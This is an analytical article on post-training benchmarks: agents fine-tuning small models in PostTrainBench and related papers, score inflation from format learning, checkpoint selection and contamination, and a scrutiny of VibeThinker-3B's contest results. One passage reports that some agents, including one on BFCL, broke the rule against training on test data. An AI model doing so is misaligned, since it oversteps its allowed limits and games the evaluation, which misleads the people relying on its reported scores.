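The effect also depends on the base model. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 4.4% to 16.4% on MATH-500, below its official version's 50.8%. DeepSeek-Math-7B stayed at 12.4%, compared with 45.6% for its official version. Its scores on three other tests were also identical to the decimal before and after training, so the ten examples may hardly have changed its answers. We can't tell from this whether the model lacked the ability or needed more training to show it.

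Agents in PostTrainBench also begin with format. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents written procedures for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation, then recorded which changes came with higher scores. The agents made most of their changes to templates and prompts in the first two hours, partly because the procedures told them to match the test's format before training. Scores improved in 8 of the 26 cases where agents chose data similar to the test, 7 of the 31 where they changed the template, and only 1 of the 35 where they trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

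### A specialist that beat Google's model

The agents had their clearest wins in function calling. In BFCL, the model reads a request and a function's description, then must write a call with the right arguments. In an invented example, a model asked for the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 5 should write triangle_area(base=10, height=5). The answer "25" gets no credit, although it is the correct area.

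Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B from 6% to 89% on this test, while Google's instruction-tuned version scored 67%. Agents usually trained the models on public collections of function calls, which give a model a lot of practice with a narrow task and its notation. In some runs, including BFCL runs by this agent, agents broke the rule against training on test data. When Rank and colleagues caught such a run, they gave it the base model's score.

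The 22-point lead is too large to be luck on what appears to be a 100-question test, but it doesn't make the agent's model better overall. Google trained one model to chat, write, program and solve problems in many languages, while the agent only needed a high score from a single scoring program. Rank and colleagues do not report the function-calling model's scores on the other six tests, and they describe such specialized models as less general.

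Later results for the same base model show that such success can be narrow. Using Yu and colleagues' procedures, an agent running GPT-5.4 brought Gemma-3-4B to 100% on BFCL. When the agent trained Gemma for GSM8K, the model reached only 40.6%, compared with 83.6% for Google's version. Training for AIME 2025 left it at zero, while Google's version scored 10.0%.

Comparing overall averages also favors the agents. An agent's average combines 28 specialized models, each tested only on the benchmark it was trained for, while the official average comes from four models that were each tested on all seven benchmarks. The gap between 23.2 and 51.1 therefore understates how far the agents were from producing a good general model.

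### From 23 to 39 in eight months

Agents have since improved considerably. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9 for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.2 for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 for its own system, which uses separate agents to propose, run and analyze experiments. That system beats few-shot prompting on all seven tests, and only about a third of its lead comes from function calling.

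Its results for Qwen3-4B show where training now adds more than a better prompt:

| Test | Standard prompt | Few-shot | TrainExplorer | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K | 41.9 | 74.4 | 88.8 | 93.8 |
| GPQA | 13.4 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval | 36.6 | 67.7 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| BFCL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |

Few-shot prompting alone produces 69% to 79% of the system's gain over the standard prompt on GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval, but only about a quarter of the gain on AIME. The AIME gain could still be elicitation, since AIME problems require long solutions, which SFT can teach a model to write. It could also come partly from leaked questions, because AIME 2025 was more than a year old by then and may be in public training sets.

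Other papers also report large gains on Qwen3-4B, but the gains are easy to misread. *ANDES* (2026) gave agents a tool for generating training data, which raised the average of an agent using the Chinese model GLM-4.7 from 14.7 to 40.2. The untrained model scores 14.3, so the agent had achieved almost nothing without the tool. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the newer GLM-5.3 on records of 350 training experiments, and its score as an agent rose from 36.6 to 48.2. They used only Qwen3-4B and a newer edition of the benchmark with six tests. The official model scores 61.2 on that edition. Their 48.2 is therefore not an advance on TrainExplorer's 39.0, which includes three weaker base models. On Qwen3-4B alone, TrainExplorer averaged 49.5 over the original seven tests.

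The papers give the same AIME 2025 score for the official Qwen3-4B, 53.3%, but a reader could mistake 26.7% for its score. In *TrainExplorer*, the 26.7% belongs to SmolLM3-3B, but the captions are below the tables, so a reader who expects them above will attribute it to Qwen3-4B. In *ANDES*, the 26.7% belongs to the official Qwen3-1.7B.

Even the correct figure for the official Qwen3-4B depends on the settings. Pei and colleagues measured 69.1% on this exam with thinking on and 20.4% with it off. The 53.3% in PostTrainBench suggests that thinking was on. A shorter length limit may explain why it is below 69.1%, and chance could explain part of the gap, since the exam has only 30 questions. TrainExplorer's specialist scored 26.7%, which is closer to the official model's score with thinking off.

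### Costs and lucky checkpoints

A leaderboard rank doesn't show what the score cost. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in March with 23.2, and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4. Each had three runs, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.4 between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Model fees were about $600 to $750 per run for Opus and under $35 for GPT-5.2. Using more tokens did not reliably raise scores either. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used almost twice as many tokens at high reasoning effort as at medium, but its score fell from 19.7 to 17.2. GPT-5.3 Codex gained four points from high effort but used 2.8 times as many tokens.

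The average also leaves out how many tokens the trained model uses per answer. Two specialist models with the same AIME score would count as equal even if one used ten times as many tokens.

Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint, one of the versions of a model saved during training, can inflate scores even when no one breaks a rule. Suppose an agent saves ten versions of a model, and each has a 20% chance of solving any given AIME question. If the agent tests each version once on the 30 questions, the best score will be about 32% on average, by luck alone. An agent that reports this score appears to have made progress even though all ten versions are equally good.

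TrainExplorer picks its final model in this way but then tests it three more times and reports the average. The best AIME score during its search was 33.3%, while no final average exceeded 26.7%. The extra tests remove much of the luck in the model's sampling, but they use the same 30 questions, so they cannot remove any fit to those questions. Balunovic and colleagues would count this as contamination, since the test helped choose the model. A cleaner procedure would choose the model on older contests and use AIME 2025 only once, at the end.

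Picking out the best results afterward creates a similar problem. Rank and colleagues describe an agent's 33% on GPQA with Gemma-3-4B as a substantial gain over the 31% for Google's version, but with 448 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than the gap between them. Yu and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's average from 23.2 to 26.9, but this improvement is also uncertain because the same agent scored 20.2 without any added procedures in Rank and colleagues' tests. The two teams also used different graphics cards.

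### Why a single score is still useful

Agents on PostTrainBench are easier to compare than most published small models because every agent starts from the same base models, has the same time limit and is scored by the same program. The low starting scores inflate every agent's gains, but they do not favor one agent over another. The rise from 9.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore good evidence that agents have improved at this task, even if much of what they teach the models is format.

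An average over many runs is also harder to distort than one selected result. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the final score combines four models and seven tests, so it reflects broad skill at fine-tuning rather than success on one model or task. That skill is the agent's, though, and a high average doesn't mean that any of the 28 models it fine-tunes is broadly capable.

Low cost is another advantage. One run costs at most about $30 in graphics card time, and the full set at most $840, so researchers can repeat it whenever a new agent comes out. A narrow score can even be the right measure for a finished model. A company that needs a small model only to call functions may reasonably prefer the Gemma specialist to Google's version if the company's requests resemble those in BFCL.

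Some of the missing information could be added without further training. Testing each of an agent's 28 models on all seven tests would take 196 evaluations instead of 28, and would show whether a model trained for GSM8K also improved on AIME and whether it lost the ability to write code. Publishing these results next to the few-shot scores would not complicate the ranking.

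## VibeThinker-3B and its 94.3 on AIME 2026

In June 2026, the Chinese social media company Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues, who built it, report that it can compete at contest mathematics with models more than 200 times larger. The scores in this selection from their technical report are percentages.

| Model | Size | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | GPQA-Diamond |
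|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 73.8 | 48.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 90.2 | 76.7 | 61.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 93.2 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 97.9 | 82.5 | 86.0 |

Only the first row comes from Weibo's own tests, so VibeThinker-3B's 0.1-point lead over DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME 2026 is no evidence that it is better at these problems.

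AIME 2026 is also too easy to separate these models. At 94.3%, VibeThinker-3B misses an average of 1.7 questions out of 30, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, misses 2.9. On HMMT 2025 and IMO-AnswerBench, VibeThinker-3B leads the same model by 12.6 and 14.5 points, so these two tests are better evidence that it can compete with much larger models. ZAYA1-8B, which uses only 0.7B of its 8B parameters for each token, also scores near the top of AIME 2026, with 89.1% listed on Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME '26 (Score)*, a page of collected results.

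### From a programming model to a contest solver

Weibo's first model of this kind, VibeThinker-1.5B, started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that it scored 74.4% on AIME 2025 and 50.4% on HMMT 2025. For the 3B model, Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which Alibaba had specialized for programming, and reached 91.4% on AIME 2025 and 89.3% on HMMT 2025.

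The team first built a set of training problems from existing ones that had a reliable answer or, for code, reliable tests. An automated process rewrote these problems, changing the concepts they combined, the outline of the solution, the conditions and the quantity to find. Stronger models, which the team's report does not name, answered each new problem several times, and the most common answer became the answer key. For each problem, the team kept several complete solutions that took different routes and threw out solutions with wrong answers, failed tests or plainly invalid steps.

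In the first stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model went through the whole collection five times. In the second, it went twice through a hard subset, which contained only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts. In both stages, the team tested saved versions of the model on separate problems in each subject, picked the version with the highest pass@k for each subject, and merged the parameters of these versions into one model. The aim was to give reinforcement learning a wide range of correct solutions to strengthen.

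Reinforcement learning covered mathematics first, then code, then science, with room for 64,000 tokens. The algorithm, MGPO, is a version of GRPO that multiplies each problem's contribution by a weight:

w = exp(−γ · D(p, 0.5))

Here p is the model's share of correct attempts, D measures how far p is from one half, and γ is a positive constant. The weight is 1 when half the attempts succeed and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. GRPO already provides no training signal on problems where all attempts succeed or all fail. MGPO also reduces the influence of problems close to either case.

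A second round of math training, called Long2Short, favored shorter solutions. Each correct attempt earned

1 + 0.2 × (s − average s)/(largest distance of any s from the average)

where s is 1 divided by the attempt's length, and both the average and the largest distance cover correct attempts only. If two attempts are correct, one with 10,000 tokens and one with 30,000, they earn 1.2 and 0.8. Wrong attempts still earn 0, and the average reward stays the same.

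Training on one subject after another can weaken what the model learned earlier. Xu and colleagues therefore collected correct solutions from the versions saved after the math, code and science stages and used them for another round of SFT. They favored solutions that the model being trained still gave a fairly low probability, since it had more to learn from those. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following instructions, such as those requiring a certain format or number of items.

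*VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka's outside review of the report, points out that Xu and colleagues did not test every stage separately. Their results therefore don't show how much MGPO, the synthetic problems or the final solution-sharing round contributed. The report also lists no scores for the base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, so the total gain is unknown too. A comparison with the 1.5B model cannot settle either question, because Weibo changed the base model, the data and the grading at once. For the new model, a language model judged the math answers alongside the usual checking program.

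### One answer from 32 attempts

The 94.3% is an ordinary pass@1 score. The model made 64 attempts at each of the 30 questions, or 1,920 in total, and about 1,811 were correct. Xu and colleagues also report a score of 97.1% using a method called Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR).

With CLR, the model makes 32 attempts at a problem and extracts from each attempt five claims that matter to the solution. It then tries to refute each claim and marks it valid or invalid. An attempt's reliability is its share of valid claims, raised to the fifth power. This gives 1 if all five claims are valid and 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if four are. The reliabilities of all attempts that reach the same final answer are added up, and the answer with the highest total is submitted. Suppose 22 attempts give one answer with four valid claims each, and 10 attempts give another with all five valid. The first answer's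 total is 7.2 and the second's is 10, so the less common answer is submitted.

CLR chooses a single answer without using the answer key, so the 97.1% is not a pass@32 score, and lucky guesses among the 32 attempts don't inflate it in the same way. But it takes at least 32 times as much work as a single attempt, and most of the rival scores come from single attempts. Xu and colleagues call both the 94.3% and the 97.1% Pass@1, which makes them easy to confuse.

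The method raised the score on HMMT 2025 by 6.1 points and on IMO-AnswerBench by 4.2. It is unclear how much the claim-checking contributed, since the report gives no score for choosing the most common of the 32 answers. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, choosing the most common of 16 answers was alone enough to raise the trained Qwen3-4B's AIME score by 6.5 points.

### Which questions could have been in the training data

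Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B cannot have included AIME 2025, AIME 2026 or HMMT 2025, because the model dates from 2024. AIME takes place each February. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) dates the release of the 2025 problems to February 2025, and Xu and colleagues cite a page on the 2026 exam that they accessed on 9 April 2026.

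Weibo's own training came much later. The team used VibeThinker-1.5B, published in November 2025, to pick hard problems for SFT, and released the finished 3B model in June 2026. Xu and colleagues give no dates in between. By the release, AIME 2026 had been public for about four months, so some of the training may have followed the exam. The release date alone rules out a leak of AIME 2026 for small models from 2025, but not for VibeThinker-3B.

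VibeThinker-3B scored 2.9 points higher on the 2026 exam than on the 2025 one. Several other small models also gained between one and six points, so this gain is not unusual. If only one exam had leaked into the model's training data, the two scores would probably have differed more. A leak of both exams would not show up in this comparison, and it is possible because the model came out after both.

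Xu and colleagues removed training samples that shared word sequences with the tests. This should catch copied questions, but they created new problems mainly by rewriting existing ones, which removes the shared wording the filter relies on. If an AIME question was among the original problems, a version with a different setting and altered conditions could pass the filter and still teach the model the solution. Spiesberger and colleagues found that filters of this kind missed most of the equivalents of test questions in Olmo 3's data. Weibo's report does not give the length of the sequences or indicate that the team checked the original problems before rewriting them.

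The unnamed teachers add to the uncertainty. A teacher that had trained on AIME 2026 could pass on answers if the training set contained a similar question, though it probably would not do so while solving unrelated problems. Knowing the teachers and their release dates would help outsiders judge this risk.

On the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked why VibeThinker-3B still identified itself as DeepSeek. Someone who appeared to be from the WeiboAI team replied that some of the math solutions in the training data came from public datasets of mixed origin. This suggests that even the developers may not know where all their data came from. It is not evidence that test questions leaked, and it does not prove that Weibo itself used DeepSeek as a teacher.

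### Eight programming contests in April and May

Xu and colleagues tested the model on new problems from eight contests that the programming site LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Of VibeThinker-3B's 128 submissions, 123 passed (96.1%), compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 124 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* describes this as 123 out of 128 problems solved, in contests held after training ended. But the eight contests had four problems each, and the model attempted each problem four times, so the test covers only 32 problems. The technical report does not give the date training ended. Still, the last contest took place about two weeks before the report came out, and all 16 of the model's submissions there passed. Weibo is unlikely to have trained on problems from all eight contests by then.

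Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in one contest, where it and seven other models each passed exactly 12 of 16 submissions. Most of these models probably failed the same hard problem every time. If so, the standard error of VibeThinker-3B's score is about 3 points, nearly twice what it would be with 128 independent problems. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is one submission, or 0.8 points.

The order of the other models is another reason not to read this as a ranking. GLM-5 passed only 76.6% of its submissions, although it leads VibeThinker-3B on the programming test LiveCodeBench by 85.5% to 80.2%. The other models' results appear to come from LeetCode's public leaderboard, where the test settings may differ from Weibo's.

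The contests are still good evidence that the model can solve new programming problems of a familiar kind, but they are much weaker evidence about its AIME score. The same training process produced its programming and math abilities, which makes real skill in math more plausible. However, programming tests without leaked problems cannot rule out leaks in the math training data.

### Does reasoning need fewer parameters than knowledge?

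Xu and colleagues explain their results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. To reason toward a checkable answer, a model has to search, test conditions, correct errors and combine steps. They argue that a few reusable procedures are enough for this and fit into a small model. Knowledge consists of many separate facts and concepts, each of which takes up room. A 3B model should therefore approach the largest models in contest mathematics but fall behind on questions that require broad knowledge.

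Their main evidence is VibeThinker-3B's score of 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. That is about 12 points below DeepSeek V3.2, although the two models score nearly the same on AIME 2026 and HMMT 2025. CLR raised the score only to 72.9%.

But size alone does not explain the gap. Qwen3.5-4B, with only a billion more parameters, scored 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond, above GPT-OSS-20B and the 106B GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 75.0%. The test has 198 questions, so a six-point difference could be due to chance. Even so, the comparison suggests a model of about this size could do better with broader training. Weibo started from a model specialized in code and then concentrated on problems with checkable answers, which could also have left VibeThinker-3B with limited knowledge of science.

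High math scores can also make a gap look smaller than it is. VibeThinker-3B gets 10.7% of HMMT 2025 wrong and GLM-5 gets 2.1% wrong, so VibeThinker-3B makes about five times as many mistakes. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, it makes only about twice as many, 29.8% against 14.0%. By this measure, it is further behind GLM-5 on HMMT than on GPQA-Diamond. The comparison with DeepSeek V3.2 fits the hypothesis, since VibeThinker-3B makes 1.1 times as many mistakes on HMMT and 1.7 times as many on GPQA-Diamond. The evidence therefore depends on which large model one compares it with, and the scores come from mixed sources.

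GPQA-Diamond is a poor measure of knowledge on its own because many of its questions also require several steps of reasoning. Two experiments would test the hypothesis better.

One way to test the hypothesis is to train models of several sizes from the same family on the same data, then test them on new contests and simple factual questions. If the hypothesis is right, contest scores should level off at a small size while factual recall keeps improving. Contest scores that kept rising just as steeply, on tests hard enough to leave room for improvement, would count against it. Comparing Weibo's two models cannot settle this. The 3B model scored 23.5 points higher than the 1.5B model on GPQA-Diamond and 38.9 points higher on HMMT 2025, but better training may explain much of both gains.

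In the other experiment, researchers would put the facts needed for each science question into the prompt. If the 3B model trails larger models because it lacks knowledge, this should close most of the gap. If the gap remains, the small model is also worse at reasoning with the facts it is given.

The hypothesis also needs a clearer boundary between reasoning and knowledge. Contest mathematics depends on knowing hundreds of theorems and tricks, and a model may do well because it has learned this fairly small set thoroughly. When a small model fails a problem, a defender of the hypothesis could always reply that it lacked some knowledge. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to decide which problems test reasoning before they see the scores.

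Newer compact models may provide more evidence. According to Sina Tech's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026), a model for phones that the Chinese company ModelBest released in December 2026 scored 123 out of 126 in an AI test based on that year's Chinese Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad has only six problems, but it requires written proofs, so lucky final answers are much less of a concern than on AIME. The "2.5B" in the headline refers to speed and may count only the parameters the model uses for each token, so the whole model could be considerably larger.

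### Complaints and measurements

VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that some users suspected Weibo of optimizing the model for benchmarks. This could mean that Weibo trained the model on test questions, trained it heavily on similar ones, or neglected everything outside its chosen tests, and each of these charges would need its own evidence.

Weibo concedes much of the last criticism. Raschka notes that in the model card, Weibo recommends VibeThinker-3B for mathematics, code and science problems with checkable answers, and warns that it did not train the model to use tools or act as a programming agent. If the model does poorly on everyday tasks, that is a real limitation, but it has no bearing on whether the AIME score is genuine.

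On Hugging Face, a user complained that the model often stopped before it had finished thinking. The developers acknowledged that its reasoning was still rather long despite the Long2Short stage, and suggested a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens for hard problems. With a much lower limit, the model would fail questions it can solve. Weibo's tests allowed answers up to the model's maximum length, so the complaint is compatible with the published scores, though it shows how much text they require. At 60,000 tokens per attempt, CLR would use nearly two million tokens on a single problem.

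Xu and colleagues cite IFEval, a test of following instructions, as evidence that training did not narrow the model too much. VibeThinker-3B scored 93.4%, higher than any other small or mid-sized model in their comparison. But the last round of training rewarded the model for meeting rules on format, number of items and keywords, and IFEval tests rules like these. The score shows that the model can follow such instructions, but it is weaker evidence that the model remained good at tasks Weibo did not train it for.

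These user reports are anecdotes, with no fixed set of questions or stated number of attempts. Weibo's scores are measurements, but Weibo made them itself and has the most to gain from them. Shortly after the release, Tech Jack Solutions advised companies not to rely on the model until outsiders had tested it, since no independent evaluation was available. No independent evaluation of the model's mathematics appears to have come out by early December 2026.

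Such a test would be cheap to run, because the weights are public and a 3B model needs only modest hardware. HMMT February 2026 would be better than AIME because scores on it are further below 100%. ZAYA1-8B and the 30B Nemotron-3-Nano score 89.1% and 90.1% on AIME 2026, but only 71.6% and 75.5% on the HMMT contest, according to Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on HMMT '26 Feb*. Developers still use the contest, and LLM Reference's *HMMT Feb 2026* lists nine models with scores from 25.8% to 93.9%. Weibo did not report a score for VibeThinker-3B. But the February contest also took place before the model's release, so a later one, such as HMMT November 2026, would be better. Ten attempts at each of its 30 questions would be enough for a useful first result.

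### Explanations that remain open

Chance cannot explain VibeThinker-3B's scores, because the model did well on all five math tests, with 64 attempts per question on most of them and 16 on IMO-AnswerBench. Learning the answer format can't explain much of them either, because a base model that almost never finds the right answer has little to gain from formatting it correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger relative of VibeThinker's base model, solved no AIME 2025 problems even after Hochlehnert and colleagues chose suitable prompts and settings for each model.

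Elicitation alone is also a less convincing explanation than it was for Qwen3-4B, because Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has no thinking mode for training to recover. The base model may still solve some contest problems in thousands of attempts, and only a pass@k test would show how many. But Weibo also trained it on many solutions from stronger models, which can teach methods that the base model lacks.

The most plausible explanation is that VibeThinker-3B learned to solve contest problems from these solutions and became more reliable through reinforcement learning. It is unknown how far that skill extends beyond familiar types of problem, or how much of the score comes from rewritten or leaked test questions. A high score on a contest held after June 2026 would rule out leaked questions but not practice on similar ones. Ruling out practice would require testing the model on hard problems of a kind that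 its training data did not cover.
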